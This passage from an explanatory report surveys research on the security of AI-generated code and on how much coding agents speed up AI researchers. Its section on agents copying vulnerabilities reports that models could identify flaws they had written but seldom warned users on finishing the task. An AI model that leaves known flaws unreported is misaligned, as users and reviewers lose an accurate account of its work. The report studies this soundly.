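| Working | 57% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| Working and secure | 11.8% | 34.1% | 37.4% |
| Secure share of working code | 21% | 42% | 43% |
| Working but insecure, per 100 tasks | 45 | 48 | 50 |

The models have become better at writing secure code. The security score has roughly tripled, and the share of working code that is secure has doubled. But an agent given 100 of these tasks now produces slightly more insecure working programs, because more of its programs work. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* uses this kind of gap between working and secure code to argue that AI output is becoming less safe, which is a fair warning for teams that ship whatever passes the ordinary tests.

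The columns aren't fully comparable because Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices, which Zhao and colleagues didn't do, and it leaves out tasks with unreasonably strict tests. Even so, Endor Labs' own earlier results show a large improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.8% in February for code that was both working and secure, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the best score in the spring was 24%.

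### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents read the code around a task before they write, and that code may contain security flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy those flaws. The study gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of the existing code.

In one experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a folder that held up to five finished ones, either all safe or all unsafe. The 96 tasks came from *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (2025), an automated system for creating tests like those in BaxBench. The agents didn't need the finished applications, and the instructions didn't mention them. Compared with having no finished applications in the folder, unsafe ones lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and safe ones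 raised it by 4.4. Unsafe applications had little effect when their weaknesses couldn't occur in the new one, so agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 91% of the new code was secure when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points, and even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had gaps of at least 25.

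That gap doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, because Sun and colleagues looked for places where copying was possible and ended up with 20 tasks from five projects. They also had no neutral version of these projects, so the 35 points combine the harm from bad examples with the benefit of good ones. They checked only that the project could be built and that one known input no longer crashed it, so some code they counted as secure may have had other flaws or not worked properly. But because each agent faced the same task in both versions, the existing code almost certainly caused the difference.

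Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's style, a common request, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to 39–55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, reduced it to 11–32 points. In the web experiment, a warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of having safe code nearby, so the agents relied less on existing code in general, not just the bad parts.

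The researchers asked each of three models whether the vulnerable C and C++ code it had written contained any bugs, and the models identified the exact flaw in about 70% of cases. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar unsafe code in about 76% of cases. The five models had rarely warned the user when they finished the task, and three never did. The researchers requested reviews only of vulnerable code, so the results don't show how often the models would have raised false alarms about safe code.

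Old flaws do more harm when a team uses agents, because the agents may copy them into new code. Cleaning up existing code can therefore make the agents' later work safer.

### The same function, written by people and by AI

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of human and AI code. It uses 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that people had published on GitHub. For each one, three AI models each wrote a function from the same written description. A security scanner, Semgrep, then checked all the versions. The table gives the share of functions in which it found at least one possible flaw.

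| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

AI code had more findings than people's code in Python and Java, but the results for C were mixed. People's C code had more than twice as many high-severity findings as code from the OpenAI model or Qwen, mainly because of buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. But the AI functions were only about half as long, and per line, Qwen's code had about as many high-severity findings as people's. About 16% of Qwen's C functions were also empty or too badly formed to read, and a scanner can't find flaws in those.

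The raw counts combine problems of very different severity. In Java, 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's findings concerned debugging code left in place or sensitive information written to logs. These problems can matter, but they are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server. In Python, the OpenAI model's code had about six times as many findings of such command-execution flaws as human-written code.

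Nobody tested whether the AI-written functions did what their descriptions said, so some may be short and clean because they are incomplete. The models are also old. The Python and Java results labeled OpenAI come from GPT-3.5, which almost nobody uses anymore. A comparison this large can estimate that model's performance very precisely, but the results may not apply to current models.

Improta and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of the model's functions and 22.7% of the human-written ones. The difference was clearest in Python, at 28% for Claude and 15.5% for people. In Java and C, Claude and people had almost the same rates of high-severity findings.

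Even this smaller gap may be an overestimate. The researchers chose the 600 tasks from those where at least two of the older AI models had produced the same kind of problem, whether or not the human version had any. This favors the human code if Claude tends to make the same mistakes as other models. The results suggest that newer models share some of the older ones' weaknesses, especially in Python, but they don't give a general rate of such problems in current AI code.

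### Invented packages

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made code that developers download from public sites. Models sometimes suggest a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, and the next person or agent to follow the same suggestion will install that code.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues used 576,000 code samples from 16 models to measure how often the models suggest software packages that don't exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open models. When the researchers repeated a request that had produced an invented name, the same name often came back, so an attacker can predict which names are worth registering for malicious packages.

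These rates describe models from before 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current agents. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error message and can correct itself, unlike earlier chatbots that only suggested code. But once an attacker has registered the package's name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. A current rate would therefore have to count the packages that agents try to install, not just those left in the finished code. Teams can avoid much of the risk by allowing only pre-approved packages.

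### What reduces flaws

Telling an agent to write secure code helps, but not reliably. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report ran SusVibes on four models from the first half of 2026. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said it had no influence on the test design or conclusions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Depending on the model, 24% to 36% of the solutions both worked and were secure. Checkmarx reports that a one-line reminder about security added 1 to 8 percentage points. In a small check, setting the models to maximum reasoning added nothing and halved the number of working solutions.

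More specific advice can work better if it identifies the right risk. In one test reported in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote safe Python programs 90.8% of the time when given advice about weaknesses relevant to the task, and 40.1% of the time when given advice about randomly chosen ones. In the original SusVibes study, however, naming the relevant type of weakness improved security by only about 3 points and reduced the share of working code by up to 7 points.

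Security advice can look more effective than it is when it also reduces the number of working programs. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model wrote working programs for 26 of BaxBench's 28 applications, and 17 of them were secure. Given relevant security requirements, it wrote 21 working programs, of which 18 were secure. The secure share of working code rose from 65% to 86%, but the model completed only one more application securely. A prompt written to match the tests produced 23 working and secure programs, though developers can't normally know which attacks to expect.

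Adding separate steps before and after coding has produced larger gains. In Kabanov's study, having the agent list possible threats before coding raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure to between 43% and 49%, and used about twice as many tokens as writing the code alone. Adding a security review afterward raised the share to between 47% and 56%, and used about two and a half times as many tokens as writing the code alone. This fits with Sun and colleagues' finding that agents can often identify flaws in code they have just written.

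Repairs can introduce new problems, however. Surikov had four Claude models write short Python programs, passed them to an AI reviewer, and had the original model fix what the reviewer found. Scanner findings fell by 42%, or by 57% when the model was also given the scanners' reports. But between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding. Surikov measured success with the same scanners and didn't test whether the programs still worked, so some of the reduction may come from code that produces fewer scanner findings without being safer or more useful.

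The choice of framework may matter more than the agent. Amplifying had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 build apps in two frameworks, then tested the apps with 33 attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 met about 85% of the basic security requirements and GPT-5.4 met about 83%. Apps built in FastAPI scored 92% to 96%, while those built in Next.js scored 73% to 75%. A framework with safe defaults leaves fewer decisions to the agent, which may explain the gap, but the study covered only 12 sessions and the apps may have differed in other ways.

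None of these measures makes it safe to skip human review of sensitive code. Haynes (2026) estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that reviewing the code from Endor Labs' test of Fable 5.1 would take about $7,800 worth of people's time. Generating that code cost $672. Endor Labs sells tools meant to reduce review work, and the estimate depends on how long a review takes. But the ordinary tests couldn't separate secure solutions from insecure ones, so reviewers would have to read them all.

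## Counting security flaws in software already in use

Laboratory tests such as SusVibes measure how often a model writes insecure code when a task makes mistakes easy. How many of those mistakes reach users depends on what developers ask for, what they throw away and what reviewers catch. Researchers can look for flaws in released software, but they first have to work out which parts AI wrote.

### Telling which code AI wrote

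Direct evidence of AI use in a repository includes a co-author signature on a commit, a pull request opened from an agent's own account, and a developer's comment such as "generated by ChatGPT" above a function. A configuration file is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone set the project up for an agent.

Where there is no trace, researchers can use a *classifier*, a program that predicts from the text whether AI wrote it. For example, commit messages that begin with an emoji or contain very neat bullet lists suggest an agent. But some people write that way too, so a classifier always misclassifies some code.

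Most counts rely on traces that AI tools leave, mainly in commit messages. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looked for AI involvement in the repairs of publicly reported vulnerabilities and found direct evidence for 448 of them, in 447 cases from commit messages. Such a count would miss developers who switch off the tool's signature or use only autocomplete.

Missing traces also distort comparisons. Suppose AI code has 2 flaws per 1,000 lines and human code has 1. If half of the code in the "human" group is unmarked AI code, that group will average 1.5 flaws per 1,000 lines, and AI code will appear to have 33% more flaws instead of 100% more. The marked code may also be unusual, since people who leave the signature in place could be more open about their work than others, or could be beginners who never looked at the settings.

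Some researchers now try to include agents that don't identify themselves. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) did so when it compared 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests. It found sustainability problems in 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of people's, but it did not look for security flaws.

### Comparing AI code with people's code

Code written before a project began using AI makes a good comparison group, because little of it can be unmarked AI code. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments that credit any of 11 AI tools. They used fixed rules, a language model and some manual labeling to discard comments about other things, such as AI-generated text. Then they matched each piece of AI code with one or two older pieces of similar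 length from the same project and in the same language. When they checked samples of the identified AI code by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files had been identified correctly.

CodeQL, a static analysis program, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Much of that gap comes from the two most common alerts, which flag code that never runs and values that the program never uses, and have little to do with security. They made up about 45% of the alerts for AI code and 51% of those for human code. Without them, the rates are roughly 5.6 and 6.6, so the rate for AI code is 16% lower instead of 26% lower. The rates of high-risk alerts are nearly the same, at 0.51 per 1,000 lines of AI code and 0.52 per 1,000 lines of human code.

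The average also combines languages with opposite results. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. This only partly agrees with Improta and colleagues' laboratory comparison, where AI code did worse in Python.

Mao and colleagues studied AI code that developers had chosen to keep, often after editing it, and most of it came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Commits with AI code were also smaller than other commits, so developers may have given AI the simpler jobs. The results indicate that a large difference in security is unlikely for this kind of use, but they are much weaker evidence about agents that write whole features.

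*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents with 4,027 from people. All date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The security check covered the 8,933 pull requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, including some unmerged ones. A program searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code.

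It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The agents differed from one another more than they did from people:

| Author | Pull requests checked | Median lines changed (all pull requests) | With a risky pattern | Undone within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 52 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Codex | 4,570 | 63 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 571 | 96 | 1.6% | 11.4% |
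| Claude Code | 241 | 495 | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Claude Code's 9.5% amounts to only about 23 pull requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 13%. Its pull requests were also more than nine times as long as people's, so each had more lines that could be risky. Per line, Claude Code was only slightly worse than people.

Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents were also active, which should make the projects comparable. But only 29% of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories, and the headline figures appear to include all of the agents' pull requests. People also choose which jobs to give an agent, so the agents' tasks may differ from the humans'. Matching text patterns is also a crude way to detect flaws. An early version of the program mistook ordinary import statements for a file-access flaw, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold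 until Kraishan corrected it.

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) started from the same public collection of agents' pull requests and found a risky pattern in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests, thirteen times Kraishan's rate for agents. The two studies looked for different things. Sakib and colleagues used a language model as the judge and concentrated on sensitive files, and 82.3% of what they found concerned the *supply chain*, the outside code that a project downloads and relies on. A typical example is installing a package without specifying an exact version, so a later, malicious version could be installed. Kraishan's eight types of weakness don't include this.

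There is no comparable figure for human developers, so the 38.9% can't show that agents are more careless than people. Human collaborators, rather than agents, introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and keys leaked in these pull requests. Automatic checks and human reviewers together missed 81.1% of the leaks before the code was merged.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which collects records of real users' sessions with coding agents, contradicts the more reassuring studies. Semgrep, the scanner that Improta and colleagues used, found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in commits that AI wrote almost entirely. That is about 3.8 times the rate in commits that people wrote alone (0.12) and 3.2 times the rate in commits that people and agents wrote together.

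Differences in human involvement may explain much of this disagreement. Developers in Mao and colleagues' sample selected pieces of AI code and fitted them into an established project, and maintainers of popular repositories can be strict about what they accept. The people who let an agent write nearly all the code probably checked less of it. They may also have been building different things, such as new web apps with logins and payments, where more can go wrong. None of these studies assigned the work at random, so they can't separate the two explanations.

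### Tracing a public vulnerability to its cause

Researchers at Georgia Tech avoid scanners' false alarms by starting from vulnerabilities that someone has confirmed and published, including those with CVE numbers. Their project, Vibe Security Radar, works backwards in four steps:

1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use Git's record of who last changed each line to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty code.
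3. Check that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model read both commits and judge whether the AI-signed one really caused the flaw.

Suppose a team repairs the SQL injection flaw in the order search. Git's history might show that Claude Code last changed the unsafe line, but Claude Code may only have renamed a variable in a query that a person wrote years earlier. The last step should catch this, although the model can misjudge unclear cases.

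Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* began in May 2025 and had confirmed 74 cases by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Six became public in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The project's dashboard, which covers the period to March 24, lists 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

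Most of the cases involve Claude Code. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, attributes this mainly to Claude Code always leaving a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Ranking tools by number of cases would therefore make Claude Code look worse because its code is easier to identify.

Zhao told The Register, for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the 74 cases are a lower bound and not a ratio, because the team couldn't detect AI involvement in the other cases. Some people have divided the 74 by the roughly 44,000 advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) that the project had scanned, which gives less than 0.2%. That percentage also depends heavily on the denominator. By the time of the later dashboard figures, the project had scanned 46,831 advisories but had found a fix for only 24% of them, or about 11,200. The 78 cases on the dashboard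 are 0.7% of those, and even this calculation counts all unsigned AI code as human-written.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The estimate is based on projects like OpenClaw, an AI assistant that its developers built largely with AI. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm only about 20 because the developers had removed most of the signatures. If AI had caused all 300, the true number for that project would be about 15 times the confirmed one. Nobody knows how many of them AI caused, or how often other projects remove signatures, so the estimate is an informed guess. The estimate also leaves out closed-source software, whose fixes outsiders can't inspect.

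### Why the count can rise without worse code

The monthly count rose almost sixfold between January and March. Several things multiply together to produce it:

count = AI-written code × flaws per line × share of flaws that someone finds and publishes × share that researchers can trace to AI.

If the amount of AI code doubled and the last two shares each grew by 70%, the count would multiply by about 5.8 (2 × 1.7 × 1.7) with no change in how secure the code was. Zhao expects the count to grow because there is more AI code. Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in the month before he spoke to Infosecurity Magazine.

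Delays in finding flaws can also make the monthly count rise. Suppose AI code adds 100 new flaws every month, starting in January, and people find a tenth of the undiscovered ones each month. They find 10 in January, 19 in February and 27 in March. The count nearly triples because undiscovered flaws pile up, even though neither the rate of new flaws nor the search for them has changed. For the same reason, a low count soon after a new model's release is no evidence that the model is safe.

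Total CVE numbers are even harder to interpret. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* modeled the number of CVEs published each month since 2017 and found that growth sped up in October 2022. Copilot had been on general sale for only four months by then, so AI code is an unlikely cause. Any rise since then may partly continue that older trend, and the total also includes flaws that AI tools found in code written by people.

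### Apps that AI wrote almost entirely

An audit can look for flaws that nobody has reported yet. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps that were *vibe-coded*, meaning that AI had written them nearly alone. An earlier version of the study had 10,517 apps and included an app if AI had made its first commit and written more than 85% of both its commits and its lines. That version identified AI's work by signatures and the style of the commit messages. The median app had about 8,000 lines, and its commits spanned about eight days.

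The researchers then examined 200 live web apps. Coding agents with security instructions searched each app's code for possible flaws, which two of the researchers checked by hand. They counted a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

They found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 apps, 182 of which (91%) had at least one. About two thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The most common kind, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, the flaw that let customer 4127 read customer 4128's orders.

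Deng and colleagues also read the commit history to see how each flaw arose. In one app, the agent left a note in the login code to add a password check later. Nobody added it, so the released app let people in without a password. The study found 50 such forgotten tasks, and 90% of the resulting flaws were serious. In another 110 cases, one part of the app had a protection that other parts needed but lacked. For example, one agent added a key check for new requests but left 11 older entry points open.

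The audit seems to have been thorough, since two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the apps without seeing its results and found no additional flaws. But the number of flaws depends on the rules for counting them, and possibly on the sample. The earlier version of the study reported 1,471 flaws in 200 apps, about a quarter more than the later version.

The 91% figure has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI makes apps less secure. A beginner who had built the same app by hand might have left as many flaws, or might never have finished it. Deng and colleagues list far lower industry averages next to their own figures, but warn readers against comparing them because the methods differ so much. The audit does establish that people are putting seriously flawed apps online. About 11% of the apps in the collection were publicly reachable.

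### Flaws per line, per change and in total

The same audit shows how a rate and a total can move in opposite directions:

| Size of app | Apps | Flaws per app | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 lines | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The largest apps had about a quarter as many flaws per line as the smallest. They also had about 22 times as much code, so each contained nearly six times as many flaws. The total matters to someone deciding whether to trust one of these apps with personal data, since an attacker may need only one flaw to get in.

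Adopting AI can have the same effect on a team. Suppose agents let a team write eight times as much code, in twice as many changes, with half as many flaws per line:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8 times |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 1 | 0.5 | Half |
| Flaws per 100 changes | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Total flaws | 5 | 20 | 4 times |

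The team's code has half as many flaws per line, twice as many per change, and four times as many in total. A vendor of coding tools could truthfully report the first result, and a vendor of security tools could truthfully report the last. The rate per line is the fairest way to compare how carefully two authors write. The total is a better measure of how much the team has to find and repair, and the rate per change matters to a reviewer who reads one pull request at a time.

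Apiiro, which sells application security software, made a well-known claim in 2025 that AI-generated code in the organizations it studied was adding more than 10,000 new security findings a month by June, ten times as many as six months earlier. This is a total, so it could have risen tenfold because the organizations had ten times as much AI code, with no change in the code's rate of flaws. The findings also come from Apiiro's own product.

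Other vendor figures count flaws per change. IBM cites a 2026 report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked passwords and keys. The report found that commits made with Claude Code exposed such secrets more than twice as often as commits by people alone. IBM also cites a December 2025 study that found 2.74 times as many security issues in pull requests written with AI as in those written by people. If the AI-assisted changes were two or three times as long, the rates per line could be about equal. Kraishan's results for Claude Code followed that pattern.

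According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Flaws per line would have to fall by seven eighths for that engineer to add no more flaws than before. Anthropic says that many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as human-written code. If that also holds for security, the typical engineer would be adding about eight times as many flaws, before accounting for any improvement in review.

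More flaws do not necessarily cause proportionally more harm, because harm also depends on how many people use the software. One flaw in a payment system can expose millions of people, while five flaws in an unused app may expose only its author. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the additional software in the app stores has hardly any users. Counting flaws without considering who uses the software therefore probably exaggerates the damage from hobby projects and understates the importance of a few widely used programs.

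### Using AI to find and fix flaws

AI tools can also remove flaws, including old ones that people made. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in widely used software, according to Anthropic. This total can't be compared with the number of cases that Georgia Tech's researchers had traced to AI code, which is less than a hundredth as large, because the Georgia Tech count includes only already published flaws that carried an AI signature. Glasswing's total comes from an intensive search of important systems.

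These discoveries were slow to appear in the public record. Anthropic's policy gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publication, with a possible extension of 45 days. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* calculated that the number of confirmed CVEs would have to grow about 50-fold by early September 2026 to match even the low end of Anthropic's earlier claim of "thousands". Sonatype, which sells software for managing open-source components, treated this as a test of the claim, but a gap was to be expected in the first few months under the policy. Because of this delay, recent CVE counts are a poor guide to how many flaws people know about.

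Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Anthropic says patching has already replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck. If maintainers receive 10,000 reports and can fix 500 a month, they will need 20 months to fix them all. In the meantime, attackers with similar tools may find some of the same flaws.

Agents now also help fix vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* found 469 fixed vulnerabilities with either direct evidence of an agent or signs that the project was set up for one. Of these, 431 became public in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025. Better labeling could account for part of that rise. An agent's signature on a fix also doesn't show that the fix came sooner than a person's would have, or that the flaw would have gone unfixed without the agent.

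Developers who catch a flaw before release don't have to race to patch it before attackers exploit it. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and has tested this reviewer on the changes that led to past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is evidence that AI review adds something to human review. But the bugs included ordinary faults as well as any security flaws. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, which matters because a reviewer could catch every bug by flagging every change.

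Even if automated review stopped a third of the flaws that people now miss, that would not offset an eightfold increase in code. With the same number of flaws per line, 8 × ⅔ = 5.3 times as many would still get through. This assumes that human reviewers keep catching the same share as before, which is doubtful when the queue is growing.

No published study appears to measure the net effect of AI coding tools on security. It would have to estimate

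net change in flaws = (flaws added with AI − flaws added without AI) − extra flaws fixed because of AI.

The repository comparisons measure the first part only as a rate per line or per change, and their results differ on whether that rate rises or falls. Project Glasswing's total counts flaws found, not flaws fixed, and people might have found some of them anyway. *SWE-chat* comes closest because it records the flaws that commits remove as well as those they add, but it covers only what one scanner can detect in the projects of people who shared their sessions.

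Company records could provide a better answer. Researchers could compare firms that adopted agents at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for output, and track confirmed security incidents and how long each firm takes to fix known flaws. They would need several years of data, because serious incidents are rare and many flaws stay hidden for a long time. They would also have to account for attackers' use of AI, which could increase incidents at every firm, including those that never adopted agents.

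## Estimating how much coding tools speed up AI researchers

AI companies use coding agents to build their next models, so how much the agents speed up their staff affects how fast AI improves. The trials and company studies described earlier are a poor guide to that speedup. METR measured its slowdown with early-2025 tools, and the records of 718 firms end in March 2026. METR's volunteers also maintained old, million-line projects with strict standards, while AI researchers write many short programs that are used for only an experiment or two.

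Staff at AI companies also get stronger models before anyone else, so outside researchers can't run trials with those models until they are released. Anthropic's employees used Claude Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another internal model that appeared to be even more powerful, which Anthropic did not plan to release.

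Working conditions at OpenAI also differ from those elsewhere. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63% at other organizations and 16.5% among individuals. Virtualization Review (2026) lists cheap access, internal training and strong support from the organization among the reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. That is about $140,000 over 230 working days, which few other employers would pay.

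Most of these differences suggest larger gains at AI companies, but one suggests smaller gains. AI researchers are experts in their own code, and AI slowed METR's volunteers down more on the types of task they knew well.

### What Anthropic has measured

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged in May. Before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level.

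These figures imply that code not credited to Claude could amount to 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024 (20% of 8), but engineers with agents are unlikely to type more by hand than before. Anthropic acknowledges that this remainder includes some of Claude's code, which its method missed, and files that other programs generated. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

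Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says that staff aren't rewarded for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding. The figure appears to be an average, although Anthropic writes of "the typical engineer". If ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day, and nine of them now merge 300 while the tenth merges 5,300, the average has risen eightfold but the typical engineer's output has only tripled.

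In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. That restriction should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has shown that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

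Anthropic's earlier evidence was more limited. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of twofold and a mean gain of more than threefold, according to a post by wunan on the forum LessWrong. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models couldn't easily replace even entry-level researchers. METR found that this judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The surveys covered different people and may have asked different questions, so the increase in the reported gain from twofold to fourfold doesn't show that the actual gain doubled in four months.

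In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure at a time when Anthropic had published almost nothing about the poll. Greenblatt distinguishes two kinds of fourfold gain. A *serial* gain is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A *parallel* gain is as useful as having four times as many staff. The serial gain is much more useful, because four researchers can't finish a chain of experiments in a quarter of the time if each experiment depends on the one before.

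Greenblatt's own guess was a serial gain of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, but Greenblatt stressed that this was rough. Anthropic has since described the question more fully, but someone could still answer "4 times" while thinking only of the parts of their job that AI does well.

### Figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

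That does not equal 3.1 additional researchers, because agents can run for longer than a person would need to do the same work. Agents also still need help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. It believes agents are meaningfully speeding up research but gives no figure for the gain in each researcher's output. Epoch AI's estimates for the engineers who build Codex don't provide one either, because they are only an upper bound on time saved and cover a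 product team rather than researchers.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published anything comparable. Google's figure of 75% for new code covers the whole company.

### From code output to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's eightfold rise in July 2026 to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output. Kwa means uplift in the serial sense. The calculation starts with a researcher who spent half their time coding before AI, and the other half on things like choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, the neutral case:

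research output = √(code × other work).

This is the rule used earlier for documents and pull requests. If code rises to 8 times its old level and other work stays the same, research output rises by √(8 × 1), or 2.83 times. For other shares of time,

researcher uplift = *M*^*s*,

where *M* is the factor by which code output rose and *s* is the share of time spent coding before AI.

Nobody knows the true elasticity, so Kwa repeated the calculation with the CES function. If coding becomes *k* times as fast per hour and people divide their time in the best way, then

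uplift = (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

which is the formula for overall gain given earlier. Anthropic hasn't published *k*. But total code output depends on both the speed per hour and the hours people choose to spend coding, which gives a second equation:

*M* = *k*^σ / uplift^(σ−1).

With *M* = 8 and a chosen σ, the two equations determine both *k* and the uplift. At σ = 2, for example, the first becomes uplift = (1 + *k*)/2 and the second becomes *k*²/uplift = 8. Solving them gives *k* ≈ 4.8 and an uplift of 2.91.

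| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is about the same whether coding and other work are complements or close substitutes, because two effects nearly cancel. If they are complements, researchers shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so they can produce 8 times as much code only if the speedup per hour is enormous. If they are close substitutes, researchers spend more hours coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same amount of code.

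An estimate based on speed would vary far more with elasticity. If Anthropic had reported that coding was 8 times as fast per hour, the three elasticities would give uplifts of 2.18, 2.83 and 4.5. Kwa therefore considers code output the better measure. But the estimates in the table agree nearly perfectly partly by luck. Kwa shows that small changes in elasticity around 1 have no effect on the uplift when code output is multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output had been multiplied by only 4.4, the uplift would run from 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 2.0 at an elasticity of 2.

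### Whether eight times the lines means eight times the code

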